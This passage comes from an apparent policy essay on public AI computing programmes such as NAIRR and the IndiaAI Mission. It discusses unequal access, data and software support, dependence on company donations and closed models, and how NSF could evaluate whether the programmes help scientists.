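India's programme is the most important of those in lower-income countries. OpenMined describes the IndiaAI Mission as building more than 18,000 GPUs of public computing capacity, over ten times the number of H100-generation GPUs in NAIRR's publicly funded systems. This comparison slightly overstates India's lead, because the Indian figure is a target for the whole country's public capacity and the NAIRR figure excludes commercial partners. India already devotes an unusually large share of its research to AI, so many Indian scientists should be ready to use the new capacity.

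These programmes do little for a scientist in Malawi because each serves people in one country or region, and most of the places with the worst access can't afford their own. National programmes can therefore make access fairer within each country while the differences between countries grow. But NAIRR requires its users to make their research products openly available, so a Malawian plant scientist could download the pest-identification model even though they couldn't use NAIRR to train it. The model would help only if it recognised the pests in Malawi's fields, and the surest way to achieve that is to include images from those fields in the training data.

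### Data, software and people

When Antypas collected comments from researchers, some said computing was their only problem. Others complained that datasets came in different formats and that they had to request each one separately. One wrote that their group was just starting with AI and needed a lot of guidance. Free GPU time would help only the first kind of researcher.

Public agencies are best placed to address the shortage of data because they own a good deal of it. NAIRR's partners offer Earth science data from NASA, environmental data from the US weather and ocean agency, biomedical data from the National Institutes of Health, and the census of agriculture. According to OpenMined, NSF has chosen ten more datasets to add, on subjects from terrain to microbes. NSF also plans to connect NAIRR with two other data programmes, one of which pays for work to make existing scientific datasets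 more useful for AI.

That second kind of spending seems especially worthwhile. Combining the nine cancer-imaging files took over 300 hours, but it required no new experiments, only people to make the files compatible. Channing and Ghosh warn that if an agency designs a format that is too complicated, researchers may not use it, however flexible it is. Researchers who measure gene activity had a very flexible standard format called MAGE-ML, but it was so complicated that they replaced it with one based on spreadsheets.

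Prize competitions can also supply an agreed test of whether a method works, which many fields lack. Channing and Ghosh report that the DREAM Challenges in biomedicine and the Vesuvius Challenge, on reading burnt Roman scrolls, have attracted over 30,000 participants. Such competitions are cheap compared with a supercomputer, but they need long-term support. CASP, the protein-structure contest in which AlphaFold made its breakthrough, received money from the US National Institutes of Health from 1994 to 2025 and has since had funding problems. AlphaFold 2 came 26 years after the first contest, so a funder expecting results within a five-year grant would have given up long before then.

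OpenMined concludes from its first year in NAIRR that listing resources on a portal is not enough, because researchers also need training and continuing help. One solution is to employ research software engineers, who write and maintain software for scientists. A biologist can then get help with installing a model or fixing an error without having to find an AI researcher who wants to write a joint paper. Participants at an NSF meeting saw these engineers as a core part of the workforce NAIRR needs (*2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC*, 2025). They left open whether PhD students should concentrate on their own subject or on AI tools, a choice that is easier for students who can get help from an engineer.

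Little public money has gone to this kind of help so far. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center reports that NSF gave it extra funds in June 2025 to support 30 NAIRR projects more closely. That is about 3% of the teams and educators that NAIRR had served by September 2026.

Fellowships go further because they change who works in a field. Schmidt Sciences' postdoctoral fellows get computing time and mentors in both AI and a natural science, and the programme tries to create careers for people who work between the two. This addresses the lack of skills, experienced colleagues and reward. But nine universities host the fellows, so scientists at other institutions benefit only when a fellow moves there.

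Institutions with few resources so far make up only a fraction of NAIRR's users. Regional centres might reach more of them. NSF has a programme for state and regional hubs, which will combine computers with hands-on teaching, and OpenMined considers this a promising way to reach such institutions.

### Depending on companies

The NAIRR pilot relies heavily on donations from companies. UIDP, a network that links universities with companies, reported in the pilot's second year that NSF had invested $30 million and that industry was contributing $80 million a year in kind. Companies probably value their own products at list price, so the true cost to them is likely lower. Even so, scientists get a lot for very little public money.

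The donors also decide what to give and for how long. NSF's list of pledges includes $24 million of computing on NVIDIA's cloud service and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and AI's effects on society, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. These gifts are useful, but a geologist fits none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's categories. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". They don't give a reason, though the companies may have given away everything they had promised.

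A closed model can also become unavailable even when the company is willing to provide it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Users regained access on July 1. A scientist with a three-month start-up project built around one of these models would have lost 19 days, about a fifth of the project. Someone halfway through classifying 100,000 abstracts would have had to wait or start again with another model, because mixing answers from two models could create a false trend in the results.

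With an open-weight model, a scientist can keep a copy and run the same version years later. Other scientists can then check the work, which they can't do if it relied on a closed model that the company has since changed or retired. Most foundation models in published research are open, so the risk that work can't be checked is still limited in much of natural science. It is greatest where scientists use general models for the research itself, as mathematicians now do.

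Open models only partly solve the access problem, because the largest ones need several data-centre GPUs to run. A scientist without such hardware may find a company's closed model both better and cheaper. Public programmes could solve much of this problem by running large open-weight models on their own machines and letting scientists send requests to them, as they would to a company. Scientists would need no GPU and little technical skill, and no company could withdraw the model. For natural scientists, this may be a better use of public GPUs than giving each team a separate allocation.

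### Do the programmes work?

Most of the published evidence consists of counts. NSF reports how many teams and students NAIRR has reached, and says that many of the teams would otherwise have found their research difficult or impossible. That may well be true, but NSF runs the programme, and teams that wanted free GPU time have an incentive to agree.

NSF's *FY2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposes evaluating the NAIRR pilot in one of three areas: trustworthy AI, human health, or environment and infrastructure. The evaluation would examine either the pilot's lessons for a full programme or its early results, using interviews, documents and descriptive statistics. These methods could reveal a great deal about what annoys users, such as the slow reviews and lack of clear recourse after a rejection that OpenMined complained about in the first year. They can't show how much difference NAIRR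 made, because they include nobody who went without it.

A better comparison group is the teams whose projects reviewers approved of but that got no resources. If reviewers approved of 50 projects in the first round and only 35 got resources, 15 good teams missed out. NSF could follow both groups and see how many of the 15 found GPUs elsewhere, switched to a smaller model or gave up. Fifteen teams are too few for firm conclusions, but later rounds have presumably left out good teams too. When there are more good proposals than GPUs, NSF could also choose among them by lottery, which would be fair to the applicants and make the two groups properly comparable.

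If NSF judged its programmes by citations, it would favour teams that were already well known. Repeat use would be a better measure for scientists new to AI, because many of them may never publish a second AI paper. If biologists who got a start-up project and some help from an engineer were still using deep learning three years later, and similar biologists who got only GPU time were not, NSF would know to spend more on engineers.
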